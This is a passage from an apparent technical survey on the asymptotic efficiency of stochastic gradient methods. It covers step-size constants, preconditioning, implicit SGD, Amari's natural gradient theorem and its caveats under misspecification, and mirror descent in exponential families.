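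Davis and colleagues later proved that projected SGD with averaged iterates also reaches the optimal covariance under curved constraints, so the elaborate method is unnecessary and the remark about SGD was too pessimistic. Their result requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, every active constraint to have a strictly positive multiplier, and H_c to be positive definite along the tangent directions. The unit-ball example meets all three conditions. The proof projects each iterate onto the surface of active constraints and shows that the projected iterates behave like smooth SGD, up to a negligible error.

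The iterates keep leaving the surface, but only by a distance comparable to the current step. With steps proportional to k^(−3/4), the average displacement is of order k^(−3/4), well below 1/√k. Davis and colleagues ran the method a hundred times, for a million steps each, on a linear objective over the intersection of two balls. The scaled errors lay along the boundary curve with the predicted Gaussian spread.

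These are limit theorems, and guarantees at finite k are weaker so far. Khamaru (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, analyses a variance-reduced method, which corrects each gradient with a more precise one computed at a reference point. The method matches the local minimax bound up to a constant factor and a factor logarithmic in k. This does not establish Fisher efficiency, which requires the constant to be exactly 1.

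### Rare events and expected loss

This section has used the empirical risk minimiser as the benchmark. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) examines when that choice is justified. (Sample average approximation is the operations research name for empirical risk minimisation.) The paper studies the expected excess loss for linear objectives over a compact convex set, with d fixed. With Gaussian data and a smooth, curved optimum, empirical risk minimisation attains the exact local minimax constant. James–Stein-type shrinkage can beat it within a neighbourhood of radius c/√k for fixed c, but the gain vanishes as c grows.

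A problem arises when the whole distribution, including its tails, may vary within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of order 1/k. If P has tails like those of the double-exponential distribution, this neighbourhood contains distributions that place an extra probability of order 1/k² on values of size k. A sample of k observations includes such a value with probability of order 1/k. When it does, the value shifts the sample mean and raises the loss, each by a constant amount. The expected excess loss therefore contains a term of order 1/k, however small the excess loss is in all other samples.

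At an ordinary quadratic optimum, the ordinary method's excess loss and the minimax excess loss are both of order 1/k, so they differ only by a constant factor. In a simulation with k = 4,096, k times the excess loss was about 2.2 for the ordinary method and 1.0 for one that first truncated each coordinate of the observations at log²(k + 1). Where the boundary of the feasible set bends very sharply at the optimum, errors in the estimated mean barely change the decision, and an excess loss of order 1/k² is possible. The ordinary method's excess loss is still of order 1/k there in the worst case, and in the corresponding simulation it was about 765 times that of the truncated method.

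The two methods have the same Gaussian limit at the 1/√k scale, so a central limit theorem does not distinguish them. Yang and Yuan attribute the difference to a failure of uniform integrability, the condition behind the coin example. Here, that condition would have to hold uniformly over all nearby distributions.

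## Why the last iterate of plain SGD usually misses the bound

The error of SGD's last iterate can fall as 1/k, like that of the empirical risk minimiser, but with more than one parameter the constant is usually much larger because one step size has to suit every direction of parameter space. With a single parameter, the step size has to suit only one direction, and the error depends only on how the step size compares with the curvature.

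### One parameter

Let the step at observation k be c/k for some positive constant c, and write e_k = θ_k − θ* for the error. Near θ*, the gradient from observation k is approximately H e_{k−1} + ξ_k, where the noise ξ_k has mean zero and variance S. The update becomes

e_k = (1 − cH/k) e_{k−1} − (c/k) ξ_k.

The new noise is uncorrelated with the old error, so the mean squared error v_k follows

v_k = (1 − cH/k)² v_{k−1} + c²S/k².

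Suppose that v_k settles down to V/k. Substitute this on both sides, use 1/(k − 1) ≈ 1/k + 1/k², and keep the terms of order 1/k². They balance if V − 2cHV + c²S = 0, which gives

V = c²S/(2cH − 1).

The substitution assumes that v_k settles down. Bottou and Le Cun justify this assumption with a lemma in *Large Scale Online Learning*. If u_k = (1 − a/k)u_{k−1} + b/k², up to smaller terms, with a > 1 and b > 0, then k·u_k tends to b/(a − 1). Here a = 2cH and b = c²S, so the formula requires cH > 1/2.

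Unrolling the update makes the result easier to understand. Apart from the starting error, e_k is a weighted sum of all the noise terms so far, and the weight on ξ_j is roughly proportional to j^(cH−1). If cH = 1, the weights are equal. The error is then −1/H times the average noise, which is also the leading term in the error of the empirical risk minimiser, and the variance is S/H². A larger c favours recent observations and a smaller c favours early ones. Unequal weights waste data, and the efficiency relative to S/H² is

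1 − (1 − 1/(cH))².

The last iterate's efficiency is 75 per cent when c is twice its best value, and 56 per cent when c is either three times its best value or only 40 per cent below it. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*, recommended c = 1/H for this reason, and advised anyone who has to guess H to err towards a larger c.

In *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (1954), Chung proved that the scaled error has a Gaussian limit with the variance V above. He assumed that the average gradient keeps growing in proportion to the distance from θ*, which excludes problems with bounded gradients, such as estimating the dose at which half of all subjects respond. Hodges and Lehmann removed this assumption, with help from Charles Stein. Only the curvature near θ* matters for the condition cH > 1/2, because the iterates eventually stay there. Their extension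 gives the limiting distribution but not the limit of the variance, which is the gap that Vos describes. They thought the distribution was the better guide in practice.

### When the steps are too small

If cH is below 1/2, the starting error and the noise from the first few observations shrink too slowly. Each later step multiplies both by 1 − cH/k, so their squares fall only as k^(−2cH), more slowly than 1/k. At cH = 1/2 exactly, the variance is about c²S·log(k)/k.

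SGD can be extremely slow even without noise. With H = 0.2, c = 1 and a starting distance of 1 from the minimum, it is still about 0.014 away after a billion steps. Each step by then moves the parameter by about 3 × 10⁻¹², so someone watching the run would probably conclude that it had converged. The usual conditions for convergence, which go back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), don't rule out this slowdown. They require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, and c/k satisfies both for every positive c.

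The threshold at 1/2 is much less sharp in small samples. Hodges and Lehmann computed exact errors for a linear gradient with constant noise. After 30 observations with cH = 0.6, the variance due to noise is 1.07 times S/(H²k), compared with a limiting ratio of 1.8. With cH = 0.4 the ratio is 1.08, although its limit is infinite. The starting error matters more at that stage. If its mean square is S/H², the same as for an estimate from one observation, the total mean squared error for cH = 0.4 is 1.96 times S/(H²k). For cH = 1 the total is exactly S/(H²k), because the first step removes the starting error, as it did for the Gaussian mean.

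### Several parameters and a fixed preconditioner

With d parameters, the step can also include a fixed matrix:

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − (1/k) B⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k).

B⁻¹ is the preconditioner, and plain SGD with step c/k corresponds to B = I/c. Let A = B⁻¹H, which plays the part of cH. The same argument as before, with matrices that need not commute, shows that the covariance of the error is approximately V/k, where V solves

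(A − ½I)V + V(A − ½I)ᵀ = B⁻¹SB⁻¹.

This is a Lyapunov equation. *Asymptotic Analysis of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives it with B⁻¹ as the limit of a preconditioner. Every eigenvalue of A must exceed 1/2, which is the condition cH > 1/2 applied to each direction. When B, H and S share the same eigenvectors, the equation separates into d copies of the scalar formula.

If B = H, then A is the identity matrix and the left side reduces to V. So V = H⁻¹SH⁻¹, the sandwich covariance, and the last iterate matches the empirical risk minimiser. No other fixed preconditioner does as well. To see this, write V as the sandwich plus a remainder D. Substitution gives

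(A − ½I)D + D(A − ½I)ᵀ = (A − I) H⁻¹SH⁻¹ (A − I)ᵀ.

The right side is a covariance matrix, so D must be one too, which means that V ≽ H⁻¹SH⁻¹. If S is invertible, D is zero only when A = I. With one parameter, D is (cH − 1)²/(2cH − 1) times S/H².

Bottou and Le Cun give another reason why H is the right matrix. Adding one observation to a sample of k − 1 moves the empirical risk minimiser by −(1/k)H_k⁻¹ times the gradient of the new observation's loss, plus a correction of order 1/k². Here H_k is the average second derivative over the sample. Since H_k tends to H, the empirical risk minimiser behaves like SGD with preconditioner H⁻¹.

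Nobody knows H in advance, but the natural gradient uses B = F, which equals H at θ* for the log-likelihood loss of a correctly specified model. The other remedy is to average the iterates, which requires no matrix.

Jerome Sacks in 1958 and Václav Fabian in 1968 extended Chung's limit theorem. Shun-ichi Amari studied learning with a fixed matrix in 1967, and in 1998 Noboru Murata published formulas for the mean and covariance of the iterates, both for steps that shrink as 1/k and for constant steps. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, accepts Murata's formulas for quadratic losses but not the proof of the general case. Murata first assumes a quadratic loss and then argues that other smooth losses are nearly quadratic close to the minimum. Martens calls the treatment of the approximation error "at best flawed but repairable, and at worst wrong".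 The proof can probably be repaired for steps that shrink as 1/k, because the iterates converge to θ*. With a constant step, they keep moving over a region of fixed size, and the formula is exact only if the loss is quadratic.

Martens therefore assumes a quadratic loss and a noise covariance that does not depend on θ. Under these assumptions, the expected excess loss is, to leading order,

(1/(4k)) tr((B − ½BH⁻¹B)⁻¹ S),

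so there is no need to solve the matrix equation to find it. With B = H, it reduces to the benchmark ½ tr(H⁻¹S)/k.

### Curvatures of 1 and 100

Consider a correctly specified model with two parameters and the log-likelihood loss, where H = S = F is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The best possible excess loss is d/(2k) = 1/k. Plain SGD with step c/k has an excess loss of

(1/(2k)) · [c²/(2c − 1) + (100c)²/(200c − 1)].

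The ideal constant c is 1 for the flat direction and 0.01 for the steep one. If c is 1/2 or less, the flat direction converges more slowly than 1/k, so the steps in the steep direction have to be more than 50 times their ideal length. The table gives the excess loss and the sum of the two parameter variances, each multiplied by k.

| Method | Excess loss, flat direction | Excess loss, steep direction | Total excess loss | Sum of parameter variances |
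|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = H (the bound) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| c = 1 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 1.50 |
| c = 0.85 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 21.9 | 1.46 |
| c = 0.55 | 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 3.30 |
| c = 0.51 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 13.26 |

The single step-size constant c that minimises the excess loss is about 0.55, but even with that value SGD needs 15 times as much data as an efficient method. With c = 1, it needs almost 26 times as much.

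The best constant c depends on how one measures the error. Toulis and Airoldi (2014), in *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients*, suggest choosing c to minimise the sum of the parameter variances, which here gives about 0.85. The variances then sum to 1.46, fairly close to the 1.01 at the bound, but the excess loss is 22 times too large. This is because a small error in the steep parameter adds little to the sum of variances but a lot to the loss.

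In any correctly specified model, the excess loss of plain SGD is more than (c/4)·tr(H)/k. The constant c must exceed 1/(2λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest curvature, so the excess loss is also more than tr(H)/(8λ_min k). In the example, that means it must exceed 12.6/k. Martens considers d parameters with curvatures 1, 2, …, d. With c = 1, the excess loss then grows as d²/k instead of d/k, and for d = 100 it is about 1,275/k, against a bound of 50/k. If all the curvatures are equal, plain SGD is efficient when c is the inverse of that curvature, but Toulis and Airoldi note that this case is not typical, especially in many dimensions.

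Steps long enough for the flat direction also make the error in the steep direction grow early in the run. With c = 1, the starting error in the steep direction is multiplied by 1 − 100/k at observation k, which is −99 at the first observation and −49 at the second. By the fiftieth, the error has grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁸. The multiplier is zero at the hundredth observation, which would remove this error if the arithmetic were exact and the gradient exactly linear, but real runs overflow or diverge. Toulis and Airoldi describe the conflict in general terms. Stability from the first step requires c < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature, while the 1/k rate requires c > 1/(2λ_min). No c satisfies both if λ_max is four or more times λ_min.

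A step of 1/(k + 100) avoids the explosion and leaves the limiting covariance unchanged. Its drawback is in the flat direction, where the offset acts like 100 imaginary observations at the starting point, as in the Gaussian example in the previous section.

### Constant steps and slowly shrinking steps

Many people train with a constant step α, at least for long stretches. The starting error then shrinks exponentially, but the error due to noise stops falling. For one parameter, the mean squared error levels off at the v that solves

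v = (1 − αH)² v + α²S,

which is v = αS/(H(2 − αH)). With several parameters and a quadratic loss, the excess loss tends to

(α/4) tr((I − αH/2)⁻¹ S),

or about (α/4)·tr(S) when α is small. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, a step of 0.001 gives a floor of about 0.027. An efficient method gets that low with 38 observations. SGD with this step needs about 500 observations just to reduce the squared starting error in the flat direction by a factor of e (about 2.7).

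A smaller step α lowers the floor on the excess loss but slows the decay of the starting error in the same proportion. To reach an excess loss of ε, α must be at most about 4ε/tr(S). Each reduction of the squared starting error by a factor of e then takes about tr(S)/(8λ_min ε) observations, while an efficient method needs d/(2ε) in total. For a correctly specified model, S = H, so the coefficient of 1/ε is tr(H)/(8λ_min), the same as the lower limit for steps of c/k.

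Preconditioning with B = H removes the dependence on curvature but not the floor. For a correctly specified model, the excess loss tends to αd/(4 − 2α), the same as that of an efficient estimate from (2 − α)/α observations. With α = 0.01, the method in effect uses only about the last 199 observations, however long it runs. Losses that are not quadratic have no such exact formula. *Asymptotic Properties of Stochastic Approximations with Constant Coefficients* (Kushner and Huang, 1979) instead studies the limit as the step size tends to zero.

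Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/k, such as ck^(−3/4), have the same floor, except that it falls as the step shrinks. The excess loss at observation k is about a quarter of the current step times tr(S), so the last iterate improves only as k^(−3/4), which is slower than 1/k. In the same example with c = 1, its excess loss after a million observations is about 800 times the bound. These steps are much easier to choose because there is no longer a threshold for c. Hodges and Lehmann advised statisticians against using them, which is sound advice for anyone who reports the last iterate. Polyak–Ruppert averaging uses them but reports the average of the iterates.

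### Implicit SGD

Toulis and Airoldi address the instability by changing where SGD evaluates the gradient. Their implicit SGD uses the new parameters, not the old ones:

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − α_k ∇ℓ(θ_k; x_k).

Because θ_k appears on both sides, each update requires solving an equation. When the loss of each observation is convex, the solution to this equation minimises ½‖θ − θ_{k−1}‖² + α_kℓ(θ; x_k), which balances staying close to θ_{k−1} against fitting the new observation.

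In many models, such as linear and logistic regression, the loss depends on θ only through one linear combination of the inputs, xᵀθ. The gradient then always points along x, so only the length of the step is unknown, and a one-dimensional search between zero and the length of the ordinary SGD step finds it. For linear regression with the loss (y − xᵀθ)²/2, the solution is explicit and equals the ordinary step divided by 1 + α_k‖x‖². Signal-processing engineers have used this rule since the 1960s as the normalised least mean squares filter. In models without this structure, including most neural networks, the equation generally can't be reduced to a one-dimensional search.

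Suppose that every observation's loss is quadratic with the same Hessian H, and that the step is c/k. In a direction with curvature λ, implicit SGD multiplies the old error by k/(k + cλ), which is between 0 and 1. Ordinary SGD with step c/(k + cλ) would multiply it by the same factor, so implicit SGD in effect adds an offset of cλ to k in each direction. With c = 1 in the example above, the offset is 100 in the steep direction, where long early steps are dangerous, and only 1 in the flat direction.

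Toulis and Airoldi prove that implicit and ordinary SGD have the same limiting covariance when they use the same step sizes, under conditions that include a correctly specified model and a preconditioner that commutes with F. Implicit SGD with step size c/k therefore still has an excess loss of 25.6/k at c = 1 and 15.4/k at c = 0.55.

One experiment tested the theory on a linear regression with 20 parameters and input variances between 0.5 and 5, where stability requires c < 0.4 but the 1/k rate requires c > 1. Each method ran 150 times on 1,500 observations for each of 25 values of c, from 1.2 to 10. The variance of implicit SGD stayed close to the predicted value throughout. Ordinary SGD did about as well for moderate c, but only with its steps capped at 0.3, and it became unstable for large c. In a second experiment, with five parameters and 1,200 observations, ordinary SGD diverged in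 almost every run at c = 7 despite the cap.

Toulis and Airoldi call implicit SGD "a superior form of SGD", and for models whose implicit update is easy to compute, their evidence supports this as far as stability goes. But a large c still increases the variance, even though implicit SGD makes it safe to use. At c = 10 in their first experiment, the formula gives an efficiency of 36 per cent in the flattest direction and 4 per cent in the steepest.

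## Natural gradient descent and Amari's efficiency theorem

Natural gradient descent replaces the ideal preconditioner H⁻¹, which is unknown, with the inverse Fisher information of the current model, F(θ)⁻¹. For the log-likelihood loss of a correctly specified model, F(θ) tends to H as θ approaches θ*, so the preconditioner improves as the estimate does. Amari proved in the 1990s that natural gradient descent is Fisher efficient, under premises that need some care.

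### Steepest descent in Fisher distance

An ordinary gradient step moves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit length of the change in θ. That length depends on the units of the parameters. Expressing a parameter in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its value by 1,000 and divides its gradient by 1,000, so a gradient step converted back to metres is a million times smaller.

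The natural gradient measures distance by how much the model's distribution changes. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with parameters θ + δ and θ is approximately

½ δᵀF(θ)δ.

There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The best small step minimises the predicted change in the loss, ∇L(θ)ᵀδ, among all δ with the same value of ½δᵀF(θ)δ. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the minimiser satisfies ∇L(θ) + λF(θ)δ = 0, so

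δ = −(1/λ) F(θ)⁻¹ ∇L(θ).

The multiplier only sets the length of the step. The vector F(θ)⁻¹∇L(θ) is the natural gradient. SGD uses the gradient of one observation's loss in place of ∇L(θ).

The natural gradient makes the choice of units irrelevant. If θ is a smooth function of other parameters γ, with Jacobian J (the matrix of first derivatives), then the gradient with respect to γ is Jᵀ∇L and the Fisher information is JᵀFJ. The natural gradient in γ is therefore J⁻¹F⁻¹∇L, and multiplying by J to return to θ gives the original natural gradient, F⁻¹∇L. Martens stresses that this invariance is exact only for infinitesimal steps, or when the relation between θ and γ is linear apart from an added constant.

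Natural gradient descent can take different steps when the same model is described by a different parameter, as a coin toss shows. Let μ be the model's probability of a 1, and let x be the outcome, 1 or 0. The Fisher information is 1/(μ(1 − μ)) and the gradient of the log-loss is (μ − x)/(μ(1 − μ)), so the natural gradient is μ − x. With step size 1/k at toss k, the estimate is the fraction of 1s so far, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. If the parameter is instead the log-odds, φ = log(μ/(1 − μ)), the same method adds 1/(kμ) to φ after a 1 and subtracts 1/(k(1 − μ)) after a 0. If the estimate is 0.01 and the hundredth toss is a 1, the first version moves the estimate to 0.0199 and the second moves it to 0.0267. The two versions agree more closely as the steps shrink, but a bad start can make them behave very differently, as a later example shows.

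### The theorem

Amari stated the theorem without proof in a 1996 conference paper, *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, and proved it in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998). It concerns the update

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − (1/k) F(θ_{k−1})⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k)

with the log-likelihood loss of a correctly specified model. If θ_k converges to θ*, then

k · E[(θ_k − θ*)(θ_k − θ*)ᵀ] → F⁻¹,

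where F without an argument is again the Fisher information at θ*. Amari had neural networks in mind, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to the output, so that half the squared error is the log-likelihood loss up to a constant. The paper observes that a rule which sees each example once can never do better than the best batch estimator, and the theorem establishes that, to leading order, it need not do worse.

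Besides reaching the bound, the natural gradient is much less sensitive than plain SGD to the choice of step. With step c/k, the matrix A of the previous section is c times the identity, so c has to exceed 1/2 whatever the curvatures are. The choice of c affects the efficiency in every direction as it did for a single parameter, so twice the optimal step requires a third more data, however many parameters the model has. Martens notes that the result extends to mini-batches. If each update averages the gradients of m new observations, the covariance is F⁻¹/(mk), which is the bound for mk observations.

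Steps of size 1/k suit only a fixed target. If θ* drifts or jumps, they soon become too short to follow it, so Amari proposed raising the step size when the current loss is high and lowering it when the loss is low. He analysed this rule with the gradient noise averaged out, assuming a minimum loss of zero, and found that the squared error falls as 1/k. This establishes the rate but not the constant that Fisher efficiency requires.

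### The proof as a recursion for the covariance

The proof below is the compact version from Bonnabel (2011), *Stochastic gradient descent on Riemannian manifolds*, with a few signs corrected. In it, e_k is the error θ_k − θ*, g_k is the gradient ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k), and V_k is the mean squared error matrix E[e_k e_kᵀ].

1. Subtract θ* from both sides of the update, multiply each side by its own transpose and take expectations. This gives V_k = V_{k−1} − (C + Cᵀ)/k + Q/k², where C = E[F(θ_{k−1})⁻¹ g_k e_{k−1}ᵀ] and Q = E[F(θ_{k−1})⁻¹ g_k g_kᵀ F(θ_{k−1})⁻¹].
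2. The new observation is independent of θ_{k−1}, so in C the gradient g_k may be replaced with its average, ∇L(θ_{k−1}). Near θ* this is approximately H e_{k−1}.
3. Near θ* the matrix F(θ_{k−1}) is close to F, and correct specification makes H equal to F. The two cancel, which leaves C ≈ E[e_{k−1}e_{k−1}ᵀ] = V_{k−1}.
4. Near θ* the average of g_k g_kᵀ is close to S, and correct specification makes S equal to F as well. So Q ≈ F⁻¹FF⁻¹ = F⁻¹.
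5. Together these give V_k ≈ (1 − 2/k) V_{k−1} + F⁻¹/k².

Bottou and Le Cun's lemma, quoted in the previous section, applies to this recursion with a = 2, so k·V_k tends to F⁻¹/(2 − 1) = F⁻¹.

For a quadratic loss with constant noise, no approximation is needed. The average of g_k g_kᵀ is then S plus a small term from the error itself, which adds V_{k−1}/k² to the recursion and completes the square:

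k²V_k = (k − 1)²V_{k−1} + F⁻¹.

Each observation adds F⁻¹ to k²V_k, so V_k = F⁻¹/k at every k, and the first step removes the starting error. The Gaussian mean in the first section is an example. For other losses, the theorem depends on the approximations in steps 2 to 4 becoming accurate fast enough.

*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) describes Amari's argument as "strong but sometimes informal" and suggests taking a rigorous argument from the theory of the extended Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing state. Martens lists four caveats to the theorem and, in a footnote, a further gap in the proof. Most of these can be repaired, though some repairs are more demanding than others.

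### Convergence is a premise

Amari assumes that θ_k reaches the global minimum θ*. Martens points out that convexity can justify this assumption, given suitable steps, but that the training loss of a neural network is not convex. For a neural network, a good local minimum may replace θ*, and a similar result may hold approximately.

Steps of 1/k can fail even when the loss is convex, as the coin's log-loss is in log-odds coordinates. Suppose a run starts at φ = 6, where the probability μ of a 1 is about 0.9975, and the first toss is a 0. The first update lowers φ by 1/(1 − μ), or about 404, to about −398. The next 1, at toss k, raises φ by roughly 10¹⁷³/k, and the run never recovers. The failure occurs because the inverse Fisher information grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. In probability coordinates, the same method from the same start computes the fraction of 1s.

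Bonnabel proves a convergence result that covers natural gradient descent. The loss converges and its gradient tends to zero if the iterates stay in a closed and bounded set, the gradients are bounded on that set, and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The limit may still be a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

Zhou and Said (2018) give the most complete repair in *Fast, asymptotically efficient, recursive estimation in a Riemannian manifold*. They assume that all iterates stay in a neighbourhood of θ* that contains no other stationary point, that the Hessian at θ* is positive definite, and that the gradient has bounded fourth moments in the neighbourhood. They do not assume convexity. For a correctly specified model and step sizes of 1/k, they prove that the mean squared error is of order 1/k and that √k times the error tends to a Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹.

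Zhou and Said move the parameters along curved paths, whereas Amari adds the step to θ. The two updates differ by order 1/k² at step k. Later steps shrink these differences, so they accumulate to about log(k)/k, which is negligible beside an error of order 1/√k. The more demanding assumption is that the iterates stay near θ*. Moving any stray iterate back into the neighbourhood enforces this, but requires knowing roughly where θ* is. For the coin, keeping φ between, say, −7 and 7 is enough if the true log-odds lie strictly inside that range.

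Amari's theorem also suggests a test of efficiency in simulations where θ* is known. If a method reaches the bound, k times the squared Fisher distance between θ_k and θ* converges to a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. A mean clearly above d indicates that the method is wasting data.

### Computing F takes data too

If the model specifies the distribution of x itself, as in the coin example, F(θ) is a known function of θ. Most networks instead predict an output y from an input x, so F(θ) is an average over the inputs, whose distribution is usually unknown. For example, in linear regression with noise of variance 1, F(θ) is E[xxᵀ].

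Amari avoids the problem for a network with a single hyperbolic-tangent unit by assuming standard Gaussian inputs. By symmetry the Fisher information is then

F(θ) = c₁I + (c₂ − c₁)uuᵀ,

where u is the unit vector along θ, and c₁ and c₂ are integrals that depend only on the length of θ. Applying the inverse takes very little work: divide the part of the gradient along θ by c₂ and the rest by c₁. Martens notes that nobody has shown how to do such a calculation in high dimensions for networks with even one hidden layer. Amari et al. (2000), in *Adaptive Method of Realizing Natural Gradient Learning for Multilayer Perceptrons*, also call computing F and its inverse "practically very difficult", and propose estimating the inverse adaptively.

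One alternative is to average over the inputs in a stored training set. The stored outputs aren't needed, because F is defined using outputs drawn from the model. But F depends on θ, so every update needs a full pass over the stored inputs, and the method is no longer one-pass. The k in the theorem includes only the observations used to compute gradients, not the inputs used to compute F. Estimating F from mini-batches takes much less computation and often works well in practice, but Martens expects exact efficiency to be lost. An estimate that converges to F as more observations arrive can restore exact efficiency, as the next section explains.

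### From parameters to loss

Amari's theorem concerns the error in θ, but the value of the loss is usually of more interest. Martens converts the error in θ into an error in the loss with the quadratic expansion from the first section, which omits a remainder cubic in the error. A similar remainder appears in step 2 of the proof, because the average gradient is only approximately linear. Both steps require the mean cubed error to shrink faster than 1/k. Amari assumes this without proof, and it is the gap in Martens' footnote.

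The assumption is plausible because typical errors are of order 1/√k, so their cubes are of order k^(−3/2). But rare, very large errors can dominate a mean, as they did in the coin's expected loss. Martens suggests confining θ to a bounded region. Another sufficient condition is that the mean fourth power of the error falls as 1/k². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean cube is at most the square root of the product of the mean square and the mean fourth power, and this bound is then of order k^(−3/2). Someone who needs only the limiting distribution, not the limit of the covariance, can use Zhou and Said's theorem.

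### When the model is wrong

Martens' remaining caveat is that the model must be correctly specified. The proof uses this assumption twice, to replace H with F and to replace S with F. A finite training set can violate it if θ* means the minimiser of the training loss and the model is flexible enough to fit every example exactly. The data distribution is then a finite list of points without a density, and the Cramér–Rao bound does not apply. Martens observes that the training error may fall faster than the bound allows once examples start to repeat, but any extra speed is overfitting, because the error on new data still obeys the bound.

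For an infinite stream and a wrong model, the formulas of the previous section give the covariance. Natural gradient descent behaves like SGD with the fixed preconditioner F⁻¹. If only S differs from F, the method still reaches the sandwich covariance, since H = F is all that this requires. If H differs from F, the preconditioner is wrong. With one parameter, c = 1/F in the scalar formula gives a limiting variance, per observation, of

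S / (F(2H − F)),

provided that H is larger than F/2.

A Cauchy model shows how much this can matter. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), with an unknown centre θ and a fixed width, and its Fisher information is 1/2 for every θ. The loss is log(1 + (x − θ)²) plus a constant, and the natural gradient update is

θ_k = θ_{k−1} + (4/k) (x_k − θ_{k−1}) / (1 + (x_k − θ_{k−1})²).

Suppose the data are standard Gaussian. By symmetry θ* is 0, the true mean, so the model is centred correctly even though its shape is wrong. The noise and curvature follow from two averages over the Gaussian, E[1/(1 + x²)] ≈ 0.6557 and E[1/(1 + x²)²] = 1/2.

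- S = 4E[x²/(1 + x²)²] = 4(0.6557 − 0.5) ≈ 0.623.
- H = 2E[(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)²] = 2(1 − 0.6557) ≈ 0.689.

The empirical risk minimiser has the sandwich variance, S/H² ≈ 1.31, and the natural gradient has a variance of 0.623/(0.5 × 0.877) ≈ 1.42. The natural gradient therefore needs about 8 per cent more data than the minimiser, because its steps are 38 per cent too long. The sample mean has variance 1, so most of the loss of efficiency comes from fitting a Cauchy model.

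A wider Gaussian makes the mismatch worse. The table multiplies each variance by k.

| Data | F | H | S | Natural gradient | Empirical risk minimiser | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (model correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | does not converge |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.623 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.595 | 19.3 | 7.5 | 4 |
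| Gaussian, standard deviation 3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.503 | slower than 1/k | 22.4 | 9 |

At a standard deviation of about 2.2, H falls below F/2 and the method no longer converges at the 1/k rate. At 3, the mean squared error falls only as k^(−0.6). The model's own formula, F⁻¹/k = 2/k, does not reflect this slowdown. It overstates the variance in the second row and understates it almost tenfold in the third.

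Replacing F with H would restore the sandwich covariance in all four rows. Unlike F, H depends on the true distribution of the data, so a one-pass method would have to estimate H from the stream.

### Where F and H agree anyway

Many common models do not have this problem. An exponential family has densities of the form

p(x; θ) = h(x) exp(θᵀt(x) − ψ(θ)),

where t(x) is a vector of statistics, h(x) does not involve θ, and ψ(θ) makes the density integrate to 1. Gaussian, Poisson and Bernoulli distributions all have this form, but the Cauchy location model does not. The loss for one observation is ψ(θ) − θᵀt(x) plus a constant. The data enter only through a term that is linear in θ, which vanishes on differentiating twice. The Hessian is therefore ∇²ψ(θ) for every observation, whatever distribution the data come from. The Fisher information is also ∇²ψ(θ), so H = F even if the model is wrong.

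With other parameters, such as a probability in place of the log-odds, the Hessian and F are still equal at θ*. The change of parameters adds a term to the Hessian proportional to the gradient of L, which is zero at the minimum. Datar and Ay (2025), in *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence*, show both cases for the family of all distributions on a finite set of outcomes. In log-odds coordinates, the Hessian equals F everywhere. In probability coordinates, it has an extra term that shrinks to zero at the target.

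S can still differ from F in an exponential family, because S is the covariance of t(x) under the true distribution. In the earlier regression example with input-dependent noise, natural gradient descent therefore has a limiting variance of 3/k, the lowest that least squares can achieve.

A neural network whose outputs are the parameters of an exponential family is an intermediate case. Here F equals what Martens calls the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, and H is that matrix plus a correction. The correction multiplies the second derivatives of the network's outputs by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. If the network predicts the conditional mean of y correctly for every input, this gradient averages to zero and F = H at θ*. A wrong noise model therefore does not harm the preconditioner, but a wrong mean function can make F and H differ if the network's outputs are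 nonlinear in its parameters.

### Mirror descent

In exponential families there is a way to take natural gradient steps without building or inverting a matrix. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by replacing the usual squared distance with another measure of closeness. A standard choice is the Bregman divergence

D(θ, θ′) = ψ(θ) − ψ(θ′) − ∇ψ(θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′),

which is the gap between a convex function ψ and its tangent at θ′. Each update minimises ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k)ᵀθ + D(θ, θ_{k−1})/α_k over θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

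∇ψ(θ_k) = ∇ψ(θ_{k−1}) − α_k ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k).

*The information geometry of mirror descent* (Raskutti and Mukherjee, 2013) proves that a mirror descent step is a natural gradient step in different coordinates. Let μ = ∇ψ(θ), which in an exponential family is the mean of t(x) under the model. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is ∇²ψ(θ) times the gradient with respect to μ. The Fisher information in terms of μ is the inverse of ∇²ψ(θ). So the ordinary gradient with respect to θ is the natural gradient with respect to μ, and an update takes d operations plus the conversion between μ and θ.

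From this equivalence and Amari's theorem, Raskutti and Mukherjee conclude that mirror descent with step 1/k is Fisher efficient for μ. The result has a much simpler proof. In an exponential family the gradient with respect to θ is μ − t(x), so the update is

μ_k = μ_{k−1} + (1/k)(t(x_k) − μ_{k−1}),

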